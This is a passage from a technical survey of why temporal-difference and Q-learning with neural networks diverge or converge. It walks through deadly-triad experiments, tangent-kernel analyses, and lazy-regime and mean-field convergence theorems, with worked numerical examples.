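The settings varied each part of the triad. Longer returns reduced bootstrapping, and four network sizes varied the function approximation. Van Hasselt and colleagues made the data more off-policy with prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large TD errors more often. They also compared ways of computing the target. Plain Q-learning, without a target network, tends to overestimate values because the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using the current network to select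 the next action and the target network to evaluate it. An "inverse" version swaps the two roles, so it still corrects for overestimation but loses the benefit of evaluating actions with a frozen network.

| Runs | Share with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning, all settings | 33% |
| Double Q-learning, all settings | about 10% |
| Plain Q-learning, one-step returns | 94% |
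| Plain Q-learning, ten-step returns | 21% |
| Plain Q-learning, from small to larger networks | 53% to 67% |
| Plain Q-learning, from least to most prioritisation | 52% to 77% |
| Double Q-learning, from least to most prioritisation | 2% to 23% |

No run produced estimates that overflowed the computer's number format. Estimates often rose past a million early in training but typically fell back below 100, whereas in the spiral they never recover. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a two-state linear example that diverges off-policy. The estimates grow forever with one weight, but with a second learnable parameter they first grew very large and then converged to the true values. Extra parameters may let networks recover in the same way, though the experiments do not establish this.

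The effect of longer returns agrees with the theory, but the effect of network size is harder to explain and remains an open question. van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to diverge less because they would behave more like lookup tables. They found the opposite for plain Q-learning and no clear trend for double Q-learning. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, a 2019 study by Justin Fu and colleagues that Brandfonbrener and Bruna cite, also found that divergence was rare, but that it was even rarer with more expressive networks.

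Runs with soft divergence usually played worse. Some still scored reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the network still ranked the actions correctly. The best-scoring configuration combined plain Q-learning (no target network) with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

The threshold of 100 flags only impossible values. An estimate of 60 counts as stable even when the true value is 5, so the table understates how often the values were badly wrong. The networks were also small by current standards, with two convolutional layers and at most 512 hidden units. No replication on this scale seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so these percentages may not carry over to newer networks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an explanation of DQN's success that is broadly consistent with these results. It credits replay and target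 networks with making training stable enough in practice without removing the instability.

### Measuring how networks generalise

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, looked for the cause in the tangent kernel. To first order, an expected Q-learning step changes the estimates by

$$Q_{\theta'}-Q_\theta\ \approx\ \alpha\,K\,D_\rho\,(\mathcal TQ_\theta-Q_\theta),$$

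where $D_\rho$ holds the frequency of each state-action pair in the replay memory. Each element of the triad has its own factor here: $K$ for function approximation, $D_\rho$ for the off-policy data and $\mathcal TQ_\theta$ for bootstrapping.

If $K$ is constant and diagonal, every pair appears in the data and the step size is small enough, the update shrinks the largest error, just as it does for a table. Achiam and colleagues prove that this survives some generalisation between pairs, provided that for every pair $i$

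$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\,\rho_j\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the condition requires all the other pairs together to influence an estimate at most about 0.5% as strongly as its own data do. No useful network comes close to meeting it, and Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so violating it doesn't mean training will diverge.

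Their analysis suggests how value estimates might start to explode. Suppose some state-action pairs never appear in the data. A table would leave their estimates at the starting values, which would be wrong but harmless. A network with strong generalisation would change those estimates whenever it trained on other pairs. If it raises them, the maximum in the target passes the increase on to pairs that are in the data, and training on those pairs raises the estimates for the missing ones again. Data are scarcest at the start of training, when van Hasselt and colleagues saw the largest estimates.

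Achiam and colleagues then measured the kernels of untrained networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. For each pair, they divided the average size of the off-diagonal entries by the diagonal entry. This ratio increased with depth but had no clear relation to width. ReLU networks often had the largest ratios. Networks with sine activations had low ratios and large diagonal entries, so they should learn quickly without disturbing other estimates.

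Achiam and colleagues tested whether this matters in training by comparing the actual change in the estimates with the change needed to reach the targets. In TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, sine networks moved their estimates more directly toward the targets than ReLU networks did, as expected from their kernels. But the sine networks generally performed worse, though the researchers had not retuned the other settings for them.

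They also built an algorithm that cancels the kernel's effect within each minibatch by solving for the weight change that moves every estimate in the batch toward its own target. It learned stably on five simulated control tasks without a target network, which supports the view that generalisation between states drives much of the instability. With ReLU networks, however, the algorithm still diverged occasionally until they lowered the step size.

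## Proofs for very wide networks that stay near their starting weights

A nonlinear model can diverge under on-policy TD only because its tangent kernel changes during training, and in a very wide network the kernel hardly changes. In 2019 Cai and colleagues used this fact to prove convergence. They describe their proof as the first to show how fast TD with a neural network approaches a global optimum, which they define as the minimum of the projected Bellman error.

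### The algorithm and its scale

Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons:

$$Q(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m b_r\max(0,W_r^\top x),$$

where the unit vector $x$, with $d$ coordinates, describes a state and an action. Each output sign $b_r$ starts at random as $+1$ or $-1$ and stays frozen. Training changes only the hidden weights $W_r$. Their coordinates start as independent normal numbers with variance $1/d$, so each $W_r$ has a starting length near 1.

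Each iteration draws a transition from the policy's stationary distribution and takes the usual semi-gradient step. Unlike plain TD, the algorithm then projects the full weight vector back to the nearest point within distance $B$ of its starting point if it has moved farther than that, and it returns a running average of the weights at the end. Bhandari and colleagues used a similar projection for linear TD, but only to keep the weights bounded. Here the projection keeps the weights near their random starting values so that the network stays close to linear.

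Suppose $B=10$ and $m=10{,}000$. The neurons' squared movements sum to at most 100, so the root-mean-square movement per neuron is at most $10/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.1$, a tenth of a neuron's starting length. The output can still change a lot. About half the neurons are active on any given input, and if each moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by $5{,}000\times0.1/100=5$. For comparison, with rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no value exceeds 10.

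Whether a movement of 0.1 is negligible depends on the input dimension. A neuron switches on or off at $x$ when $W_r^\top x$ crosses zero, and this product is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size at the start. For a given input, the product starts within 0.1 of zero for about 14% of neurons when $d=3$ and 68% when $d=100$.

### How the proof works

The first step replaces the network by its linearisation at the starting weights:

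$$\hat Q(x;W)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m b_r\,\mathbf 1\{W_r(0)^\top x>0\}\,W_r^\top x.$$

The starting weights now permanently determine which neurons are active on which inputs, so this is a linear model with $md$ fixed random features. The functions it can produce with weights inside the ball form a convex set, so applying the Bellman operator and then projecting onto this set is a contraction, as in linear TD. This contraction has exactly one fixed point, $\hat Q^*$, which some weights $W^*$ produce. The projected Bellman error is zero at $\hat Q^*$.

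The second step applies the monotonicity inequality for linear TD. If the updates came from $\hat Q$, each expected step of size $\eta$ would satisfy

$$\|W(t+1)-W^*\|^2\le\|W(t)-W^*\|^2$$
$$-\,\big(2\eta(1-\gamma)-8\eta^2\big)\,\|\hat Q_t-\hat Q^*\|_\mu^2,$$

where $\hat Q_t$ is the linearised estimate at the current weights. Pulling the weights back into the ball does no harm, because $W^*$ lies inside it. With $\eta=(1-\gamma)/8$ and a starting distance of at most $B$, summing over $T$ steps as for linear TD shows that the average squared gap between $\hat Q_t$ and $\hat Q^*$ is at most $8B^2/((1-\gamma)^2T)$.

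Averaging the weights matters here. Since $\hat Q$ is linear in $W$, its estimate at the average weights is the average of its estimates over the training steps, and the squared error of an average never exceeds the average squared error.

The third step bounds the difference between the real network and its linearisation. A neuron can have switched between active and inactive on input $x$ only if its weights have moved by at least $|W_r(0)^\top x|$. Neurons move by at most $B/\sqrt m$ on average so, under an assumption about the data, the share that can have switched is at most a constant times $B/\sqrt m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared difference between the network and its linearisation is at most $4B^2$ times that share, so it is at most of order $B^3/\sqrt m$.

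The corresponding difference between the two expected updates is of order $B^{3/2}/m^{1/4}$. In the inequality for $\|W(t+1)-W^*\|^2$, this difference is multiplied by the distance to $W^*$, which is of order $B$. The resulting error of order $B^{5/2}/m^{1/4}$ is the term that shrinks most slowly as the network widens.

### The theorem and its assumption on the data

For expected updates, the averaged weights give an estimate $Q_{\text{out}}$ with

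$$\mathbb E\,\|Q_{\text{out}}-\hat Q^*\|_\mu^2\ \le\ \frac{16B^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,T}+O\Big(\frac{B^3}{m^{1/2}}+\frac{B^{5/2}}{m^{1/4}}\Big).$$

For sampled updates, the first term becomes $16(B^2+\sigma^2)/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the update and is of order $B^2$. The step size is the smaller of $1/\sqrt T$ and $(1-\gamma)/8$. The width terms stay the same, so longer training cannot remove them.

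The expectation includes the random starting weights, so "global" means that a typical random start leads to the optimum, though some starts may not. Cai and colleagues state the theorem for independent draws and one hidden layer, and extend it in appendices to a single trajectory and to deeper networks.

The assumption on the data is that, for some constant $c_0$, the share of inputs within a distance $\tau$ of any plane through the origin is at most $c_0\tau$. This holds if the inputs have a bounded density on the unit sphere. The assumption rules out any environment with finitely many states and actions, because a plane can pass through an input that has positive probability, while the bound at $\tau=0$ is zero. The bound also hides a dependence on the dimension $d$, since $c_0$ grows like $\sqrt d$ for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere.

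With $B=10$, $m=10{,}000$ and all hidden constants set to 1, the two width terms are 10 and about 32, which makes the bound on squared error useless when no value exceeds 10. Reducing the larger term to 1 takes $10^{10}$ neurons. The theorem explains why width helps, but it doesn't guarantee a small error at widths used in practice.

The limit $\hat Q^*$ may also differ from the true value function $Q^\pi$. Its root-mean-square distance from $Q^\pi$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance from $Q^\pi$ to the nearest function in the linearised class. The 1997 theorem for linear TD has the same factor.

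### Why scaling up the output stops the spiral

Agazzi and Lu reached the lazy regime by a different route, also in 2019. They multiply the output of a smooth model by a large number $\alpha$ and slow the weights to match:

$$\dot\theta=\frac1\alpha\,J(\theta)^\top D\big(\bar r+\gamma P\,\alpha V(\theta)-\alpha V(\theta)\big).$$

$J$ is the gradient matrix, $D$ the visiting frequencies, $P$ the transition probabilities and $\bar r$ the expected rewards, as in the earlier sections. With a larger $\alpha$, the weights have to move less to produce a given change in the estimates, so the model's gradients change less during that move.

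Agazzi and Lu's first theorem covers over-parametrised models, in which small weight changes can move the estimates at all states independently. This requires finitely many states and at least as many weights as states. If the starting output is small enough and $\alpha$ is large enough, the scaled estimates converge exponentially to the true value function. If the starting output is also of order $1/\alpha$, the weights move only a distance of order $1/\alpha$. Unlike Brandfonbrener and Bruna's theorem, it places no condition on how reversible the environment is. They concede that over-parametrisation is unrealistic in applications such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

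The second theorem allows fewer weights than states. It assumes that the starting output is zero and that the rank of $J$ is constant near the starting weights. For large enough $\alpha$, the estimates converge exponentially to a fixed point where the projected Bellman error is zero. The projection is onto the model's tangent plane at that fixed point, meaning the set of functions the model can reach from there by small weight changes. For one-step TD, the limit's error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error on the tangent plane at the starting weights, plus a term of order $1/\alpha$. Both theorems are about the noiseless flow, though Agazzi and Lu explain how standard arguments extend them to sampled updates with shrinking steps.

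They tested the second theorem on the spiral. To meet its conditions, they shifted the curve and the solution together so that the starting estimates are zero and the true values are $(-10,7,3)$. The shift leaves the original update unchanged, and the weight still diverges with $\alpha=1$ but converges with $\alpha=100$.

A short calculation shows why. Near the start, the curve is almost a straight line in the direction $(2.10,\,6.43,\,-8.53)$, so the scaled model behaves like a linear model with that one feature and with $u=\alpha\theta$ as its weight. The starting push on $u$ is 17.4, the same as in the earlier table for the spiral. As $u$ increases, the push falls by about 30.6 per unit, and this coefficient is positive because the data are on-policy. The push therefore reaches zero at $u\approx0.57$. With $\alpha=100$, $\theta$ has then moved only 0.0057, about a quarter of a degree around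 the spiral. Without scaling, the curve bends away before the push can reach zero. (A factor of 2 would already create a resting point, about a tenth of a turn from the start.)

Scaling removed the divergence, but the weight settles at a poor value. The final estimates are about $(1.2,\,3.6,\,-4.8)$, with a root-mean-square error of 8.1, compared with 7.3 for the all-zero estimates at the start. The one available direction is nearly useless for representing the true values.

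Ordinary networks already have some of this scaling, because a common choice of random starting weights is equivalent to $\alpha=\sqrt N$ for one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. But Agazzi and Lu used much larger factors in their network simulations, 100 for 10 neurons and 500 for 100 neurons, so the convergence they saw is little evidence of how networks behave at the usual scale.

### Removing the projection, or tightening it

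Practitioners rarely pull a network's weights back toward their starting point. Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021) proved a bound for plain TD without this step in *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*. They use the same kind of ReLU network, with neurons paired so that their outputs initially cancel and every estimate starts at zero.

They assume that an infinitely wide version of the linearised model represents the true value function exactly:

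$$V(x)=\mathbb E_w\big[v(w)^\top x\;\mathbf 1\{w^\top x\ge0\}\big],\qquad \|v(w)\|\le\nu,$$

where $w$ is a random starting neuron and $v(w)$ states how that neuron should move. This form of realizability makes it easy to write down good weights: shift each neuron from its start by $b_r\,v(W_r(0))/\sqrt m$. The proof then tracks the distance to these weights.

As long as no neuron has moved farther than $\lambda/\sqrt m$, for a suitable $\lambda$, the network stays close to linear and the expected distance shrinks until the error is small. To show that no neuron moves farther than this, Cayci and colleagues bound the systematic part of each neuron's movement by the accumulated value error and use a concentration inequality to bound the random part. With high probability, all the neurons stay within the limit for the planned number of steps. The algorithm has to stop then, because the proof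 does not rule out the weights leaving the region later.

Their second algorithm instead tightens the projection, keeping *each neuron* within $R/\sqrt m$ of its start, where $R$ must exceed $\nu$. The total movement is then at most $R$, so the new set lies inside a ball of the kind Cai and colleagues use. In that ball, a single neuron could account for all the movement the ball permits and, with $B=10$, move ten times its starting length. The per-neuron limit rules this out. If a share of order $R/\sqrt m$ of the neurons switches and each moves by at most $R/\sqrt m$, the departure from linearity is of order $R^2/\sqrt m$. Its square falls like $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, which reduces the required width.

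The exponent is much better, but the constants are large. With $d=10$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\nu=1$, $R=1.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula from Cayci and colleagues requires about 3 billion neurons to guarantee an eventual error of 0.3, for a value function that cannot exceed 0.5.

### Deeper networks and faster rates

In 2023, Tian and colleagues proved a bound for networks with any number of hidden layers, trained on independent samples or a single trajectory. They require a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLUs but allows smooth approximations to them. Their algorithm projects the weights onto a ball of fixed radius, and they compare the result with the best network in that ball instead of the best linearised function. The squared error, averaged over the run, is bounded by a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ plus a width term of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms.

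A further term depends on how closely the best network in the ball fits the true value function. If that network is within 0.01 of the true value at every state, the theorem bounds the *squared* error by a constant times 0.01, so the error itself is bounded only by a constant times 0.1. The proof's only assumption about the policy is ordinary mixing.

The algorithm of Cayci and colleagues limits each neuron to a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, but the total allowed movement is constant, as it is in the method of Tian and colleagues. Tian and colleagues nevertheless present their fixed radius as an advance over shrinking-radius methods, including this one. The comparison matters more for deep ReLU networks, where a 2020 proof by Xu and Gu confines the entire network to a shrinking ball, according to Tian and colleagues. On three small control tasks, Tian and colleagues found that a constant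 radius gave clearly better results than one proportional to $1/\sqrt m$.

For sampled updates, all the bounds so far on the squared error shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ or slower. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Wen and Zhang, 2024) improves this to $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth networks of any depth trained on a single trajectory. The bound also holds for the last iterate, so the algorithm doesn't need to average its iterates.

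Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\nabla Q\,\nabla Q^\top$ over the data, with gradients taken at the starting weights. Errors in directions that $\Sigma$ sends to zero are harmless, as with redundant features in linear TD, so Ke and colleagues measure the distance to a solution that agrees with the current weights in those directions. They assume that every nonzero eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at least $\lambda_0>0$ for all large enough widths, and the weights then converge quickly.

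The faster rate depends heavily on this assumption. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to the mean squared length of the gradient, so if $n$ state-action pairs have linearly independent gradients, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is at most a constant divided by $n$. The error bound contains $1/(\lambda_0^2T)$, so the number of steps it requires can grow like $n^2$. With infinitely many states, the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel generally approach zero, and no fixed $\lambda_0$ works. The faster rate is therefore most informative when there are few states, and in that case a lookup table would also be sufficient.

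The table compares the results by how the required width and number of steps grow as the target root-mean-square error $\epsilon$ shrinks. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the error of the best available function.

| Result | Network | What limits the movement | Data | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2019 | One hidden layer, ReLU | Ball around all the weights | Independent | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
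| Agazzi and Lu, 2019, first theorem | Any smooth model, finitely many states | Large output scale | Noiseless flow | At least as many weights as states | Time of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Cayci and colleagues, 2021, no projection | One hidden layer, ReLU | Early stopping | Independent | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Cayci and colleagues, 2021, per-neuron limit | One hidden layer, ReLU | Ball around each neuron | Independent | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
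| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | Any depth, smooth | Ball around all the weights | Independent or one trajectory | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Ke and colleagues, 2024 | Any depth, smooth | Ball around all the weights | One trajectory | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

Lee and Orabona removed the projection from linear TD and kept the same convergence rate, but projection is still used with networks. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) treats problems where the agent cannot see the full state. After each TD step, its algorithm projects the weights of every layer back onto a ball around their starting values. Tian and colleagues conjecture that TD without projection converges with high probability if it starts within a distance of order $\sqrt m$ of weights that represent the true value function exactly. They report a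 proof only for networks with one hidden layer.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) derives an exact formula for the estimates of an infinitely wide ReLU network in a deterministic environment. The formula allows the minibatches to change over time and keeps the targets frozen during each stretch of training. The kernel stays constant throughout, although the order of the batches affects the final estimates. This brings the lazy regime closer to training with replay, but it gives no error bound for a finite-width network.

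### The best function in a nearly fixed set

The main objection to these results is to calling the limit an "optimum". In the theorem of Cai and colleagues, the limit is only the best solution available to a linear model with features fixed by the random starting weights. Such a model cannot learn which aspects of a state matter, and learning this is a common reason for using a deep network. Agazzi and Lu make the same point about their own theorems, describing limited expressive power as the trade-off for guaranteed convergence.

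Cai and colleagues argue that the set of functions is rich when the network is wide. At infinite width, it consists of the network's starting function plus every function of norm at most $B$ in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space is built from the tangent kernel, and a function's norm measures how far the weights must move to produce it. If the set contains the Bellman update of the limit $\hat Q^*$, the projection leaves that update unchanged, so $\hat Q^*$ is the true value function.

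Cayci and colleagues object that the leftover error has no explicit bound and might not vanish even as both the width and the radius grow. A symmetry in the function class shows that they are right about the network as written. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{w^\top x>0\}$ equals one half plus half the sign of $w^\top x$, except where $w^\top x$ is zero. Multiplied by a linear function of $x$, the constant part gives a linear function and the sign part gives an even function, which takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Every function in the class is therefore a linear function plus an even one. If the inputs include both $x$ and $-x$, the class cannot approximate a value function such as the cube of one coordinate arbitrarily well at any width.

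Cayci and colleagues fix this by adding a constant coordinate to every input, which gives each neuron a bias term. The kernel is then universal, meaning that functions in its space can approximate any continuous function on a compact set of states as closely as desired. Cai and colleagues' answer therefore holds with a bias term and an unlimited radius.

Universality guarantees that the space contains a good approximation, but it doesn't limit how large that function's norm is. A closer approximation may need a much larger norm, and hence a larger radius $B$. To keep the width term $B^{5/2}/m^{1/4}$ constant, the width $m$ has to grow like $B^{10}$, so doubling the radius takes 1,024 times as many neurons.

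Tian and colleagues expect their theorem to be most relevant at moderate widths, around 100 neurons per layer, because a network that is too wide is so close to linear that it gains little over random features, and one that is too narrow makes the error term of order $1/\sqrt m$ too large. In their experiments, the gradients of networks of about this width changed noticeably during training, so the features were not fixed. But at a width of 100, $1/\sqrt m$ is 0.1 before multiplying by any constants, and the theorem's bound on the squared error may well be too loose to explain the good results.

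*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows directly that TD can change a network's features. It studies finite-width ReLU networks with both layers trained, in a constructed family of environments where the targets depend on unknown quadratic functions of a $d$-dimensional observation. The first informative TD step already aligns the hidden layer with the quadratic signal. On average, that step moves the predictions toward the signal $2(d+1)$ times as strongly as a step that trains only the output layer (22 times for $d=10$).

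Li and colleagues show that freezing the hidden layer would hurt performance in their environments, but this settles only part of the dispute. Training only the output layer is a weaker competitor than the linearised model of Cai and colleagues, which also trains the hidden weights and whose tangent kernel already describes the effect of a single small step on them. Li and colleagues do not show that a network which leaves the lazy regime finds better values than the best function in the linearised set.

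Leaving the lazy regime also makes it harder to prove that training reaches an optimum, even with fixed targets. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers networks that mix wide and narrow layers and allows larger steps than lazy training does. Its theorem guarantees only that gradient descent comes close to a stationary point, which may be far from a global minimum.

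## Proofs for wide networks whose features change

In the lazy regime, TD converges because the network's features hardly change, which limits it to the best function in a nearly fixed set. The mean-field regime, in which neurons move appreciably, removes this limit. With $M$ neurons, the value estimate is

$$V(s)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\varphi(s;\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ holds all the weights of neuron $i$, and $\varphi$ is its output, for example $\tanh(c)\tanh(w^\top s+b)$ with $\theta=(c,w,b)$. The strongest theorem about TD in this regime, from October 2026, proves convergence, but under a condition so strict that the learned values can be almost useless.

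### Training as the motion of a distribution

The value doesn't depend on how we number the neurons, only on how many have which weights. If $\nu$ is the distribution of neurons over possible weights, then

$$V(s;\nu)=\int\varphi(s;\theta)\,\nu(d\theta).$$

As with fixed targets, this is linear in $\nu$, although $\varphi$ is nonlinear in the weights.

The expected TD update moves a neuron with weights $\theta$ at the velocity

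$$g_\nu(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\delta_\nu\,\nabla_\theta\varphi(s;\theta)\big],\qquad \delta_\nu=r+\gamma V(s';\nu)-V(s;\nu).$$

Each neuron's update depends on the shared TD errors and the neuron's own gradient, so neurons influence one another only through the errors. With infinitely many neurons and infinitely small steps, the distribution $\nu$ of neuron parameters follows the continuity equation $\partial_t\nu=-\nabla\cdot(\nu g_\nu)$.

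### Why TD still has no energy

The velocity points down the gradient of $U_\nu(\theta)=-\mathbb E[\delta_\nu\,\varphi(s;\theta)]$, a function over possible neurons that changes as the neurons move. With fixed targets this does no harm, because $U_\nu$ is always the derivative of a single loss with respect to the distribution, and that loss falls as the neurons follow the velocity.

TD has no such loss. Adding a few neurons with weights $\theta'$ changes the landscape at $\theta$ in proportion to

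$$\mathbb E[\varphi(s;\theta)\,\varphi(s;\theta')]-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\varphi(s;\theta)\,\varphi(s';\theta')].$$

An energy can exist only if this influence is equally strong in both directions. As before, the second term generally breaks this symmetry unless the chain is reversible. *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives the lack of an energy as the reason earlier mean-field proofs do not apply to TD.

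The inequality behind linear TD does survive. For two distributions $\nu$ and $\tilde\nu$ whose values differ by $\Delta V$, on-policy data give

$$\int(U_\nu-U_{\tilde\nu})\,d(\nu-\tilde\nu)=\mathbb E\big[\Delta V(s)^2\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\Delta V(s)\,\Delta V(s')\big]$$
$$\ge(1-\gamma)\,\|\Delta V\|_\mu^2.$$

This would be enough if training could remove neurons in one place and add them in another, since the value responds linearly to such changes. But training can only move neurons gradually, and the value responds nonlinearly to their movement. Each proof below has to deal with this mismatch.

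### If training settles, the values are right

Agazzi and Lu assume that the distribution of weights converges, and show that the limit then gives the true value function in every state the policy visits. Their neurons have the form $\omega_0\,\phi(s;\bar\omega)$, where $\omega_0$ is the output weight, $\bar\omega$ are the hidden weights, and $\phi$ is bounded and smooth. Besides a technical regularity condition, they also assume that sums of such neurons can approximate any value function and that the starting distribution covers all possible hidden weights. Setting every output weight to zero and drawing the hidden weights from a Gaussian satisfies the assumption about the starting distribution.

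At a fixed point no neuron's output weight is moving, so $\mathbb E[\delta_\nu\,\phi(s;\bar\omega)]=0$ for the hidden weights $\bar\omega$ of every neuron present. If neurons with all possible hidden weights are present, the Bellman error is uncorrelated with every function $\phi(\cdot\,;\bar\omega)$. Sums of these functions can approximate any function, including the Bellman error, so the Bellman error must be zero. This core argument doesn't use a loss function, and it also works for irreversible chains. But it requires infinite width, because with $M$ neurons the error only has to be uncorrelated with $M$ functions.

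The proof must also show that the coverage survives training. The starting neurons are like a sheet stretched across the space of hidden weights, with height equal to the output weight. A continuous flow can bend this sheet but cannot tear it in finite time. The sheet could still thin out to nothing in the limit, so Agazzi and Lu add a proof by contradiction. Near a wrong fixed point, the Bellman error is almost constant and correlates with some $\phi(\cdot\,;\bar\omega)$. The output weights of neurons with hidden weights near that $\bar\omega$ then grow steadily, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution is settling at that fixed point.

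In Agazzi and Lu's lazy theorem for models with fewer weights than states, training converges, but possibly to a poor approximation. If training converges here, the limit is exactly right, but convergence has not been proved. The neurons might circulate forever or grow without bound. Agazzi and Lu thought that, because of the strong nonlinearity, convergence guarantees could not yet be proved even for supervised learning.

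### A bound on the best moment of training

Zhang and colleagues do bound the error at a finite time. They multiply the network's output by a scale $\alpha$, so that $Q(x;\nu)=\alpha\int\sigma(x;\theta)\,\nu(d\theta)$, where $x$ is a state and action and $\sigma$ is a bounded, smooth neuron. The comparison function $Q^*$ has zero projected Bellman error over all infinitely wide networks with $\alpha=1$. This class includes networks with any distribution of hidden weights, not just linearised ones, so it is much richer than a lazy network's. If training runs for a time $T$ with its speed scaled by $1/\alpha^2$, then

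$$\inf_{t\le T}\ \|Q_t-Q^*\|_\mu^2\ \le\ \frac{\bar D^2}{2(1-\gamma)\,T}+\frac{C_*}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}.$$

Here $\bar D^2$ is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how much a distribution of neurons that produces $Q^*$ differs from the Gaussian starting distribution. The constant $C_*$ depends on $\bar D$, the reward bound and the smoothness of the neurons. The first term goes to zero with longer training, but only a larger output scale reduces the second.

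With a larger scale $\alpha$, the neurons need to move less to represent $Q^*$ exactly. The starting neurons' outputs cancel on average, and the scale multiplies each neuron's contribution. With $\alpha=100$, it is therefore enough to replace 1% of the neurons with ones from the distribution that produces $Q^*$ at scale 1. Shifting all the neurons slightly can also produce $Q^*$, and it requires a smaller root-mean-square movement. Zhang and colleagues measure this movement by the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one distribution into the other under the best matching. The resulting distribution is at most $\bar D/\alpha$ from the starting one.

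Their proof tracks the distance $W$ from the current distribution to this solution. With training speed $\eta$, it satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{W^2}{2}\ \le\ -\eta\,(1-\gamma)\,\|Q_t-Q^*\|_\mu^2+\frac{\eta\,C_*}{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the familiar inequality from linear TD. The second accounts for the curvature of the neurons. Movements of size $1/\alpha$ cause second-order errors of size $1/\alpha^2$, which become errors of size $1/\alpha$ when multiplied by the output scale $\alpha$.

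$W$ shrinks while the value error is above its floor, so the distribution stays within $2\bar D/\alpha$ of its starting point until the error reaches that floor. The next table uses $\gamma=0.9$ and, for illustration, $\bar D=C_*=1$. Each weight starts at a typical size of 1.

| Output scale $\alpha$ | Floor on the squared error | Largest movement of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
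| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The theorem therefore guarantees accurate values only when the features barely move. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and correctly distinguish their result from a lazy one, in which $\alpha=\sqrt m$ for width $m$ and the movement disappears as the network widens. In their result, $\alpha$ can stay fixed at any width. But a lazy network with a million neurons has $\alpha=1{,}000$, which puts it in the last row. The paper's abstract says the features converge to the optimal ones, but the theorem supports this only in the sense that some optimal distribution lies very close to the initial one.

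The guarantee also covers only the best iterate. Once the error has reached its floor, the inequality no longer ensures that $W$ shrinks, and the error may rise again. The agent cannot identify the best iterate afterwards because $Q^*$ is unknown.

For a finite network of $m$ neurons trained with finite steps, the bound has an extra term of roughly $Be^{BT}/\sqrt m$, where $B$ depends on $\alpha$ and the neurons, and a similar term for the step size. If $BT=10$, the exponential is about 22,000, and it takes about 500 million neurons to cancel it. A follow-up, *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), extends the approach to an agent that improves its policy while TD evaluates it.

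### Convergence with noise and a weight penalty

Settai and colleagues obtain a last-iterate guarantee by changing the dynamics in two ways. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ pulls every weight toward zero, and random noise of strength $\tau$ jostles every neuron. Write $\bar\nu$ for the distribution that computes the targets and $\nu$ for the one in training. With $\bar\nu$ frozen, training minimises

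$$F(\bar\nu,\nu)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r+\gamma V(s';\bar\nu)-V(s;\nu))^2\big]$$
$$+\ \tfrac\lambda2\int\|\theta\|^2\,\nu(d\theta)-\tau\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu),$$

where the entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$ is larger the more widely the neurons spread. This is the two-argument loss of Asadi and colleagues with two extra terms. It is convex in $\nu$ and has exactly one minimiser, which we can call $\mathcal M(\bar\nu)$. At the minimiser, the density of neurons with weights $\theta$ is proportional to

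$$\exp\Big(\tfrac1\tau\big(\mathbb E[\delta\,\varphi(s;\theta)]-\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2\big)\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error at the minimiser. Neurons gather where they reduce the error most, the penalty keeps them near the origin, and the noise spreads them out. Because the noise reaches everywhere, no neuron stays stuck in an inactive region.

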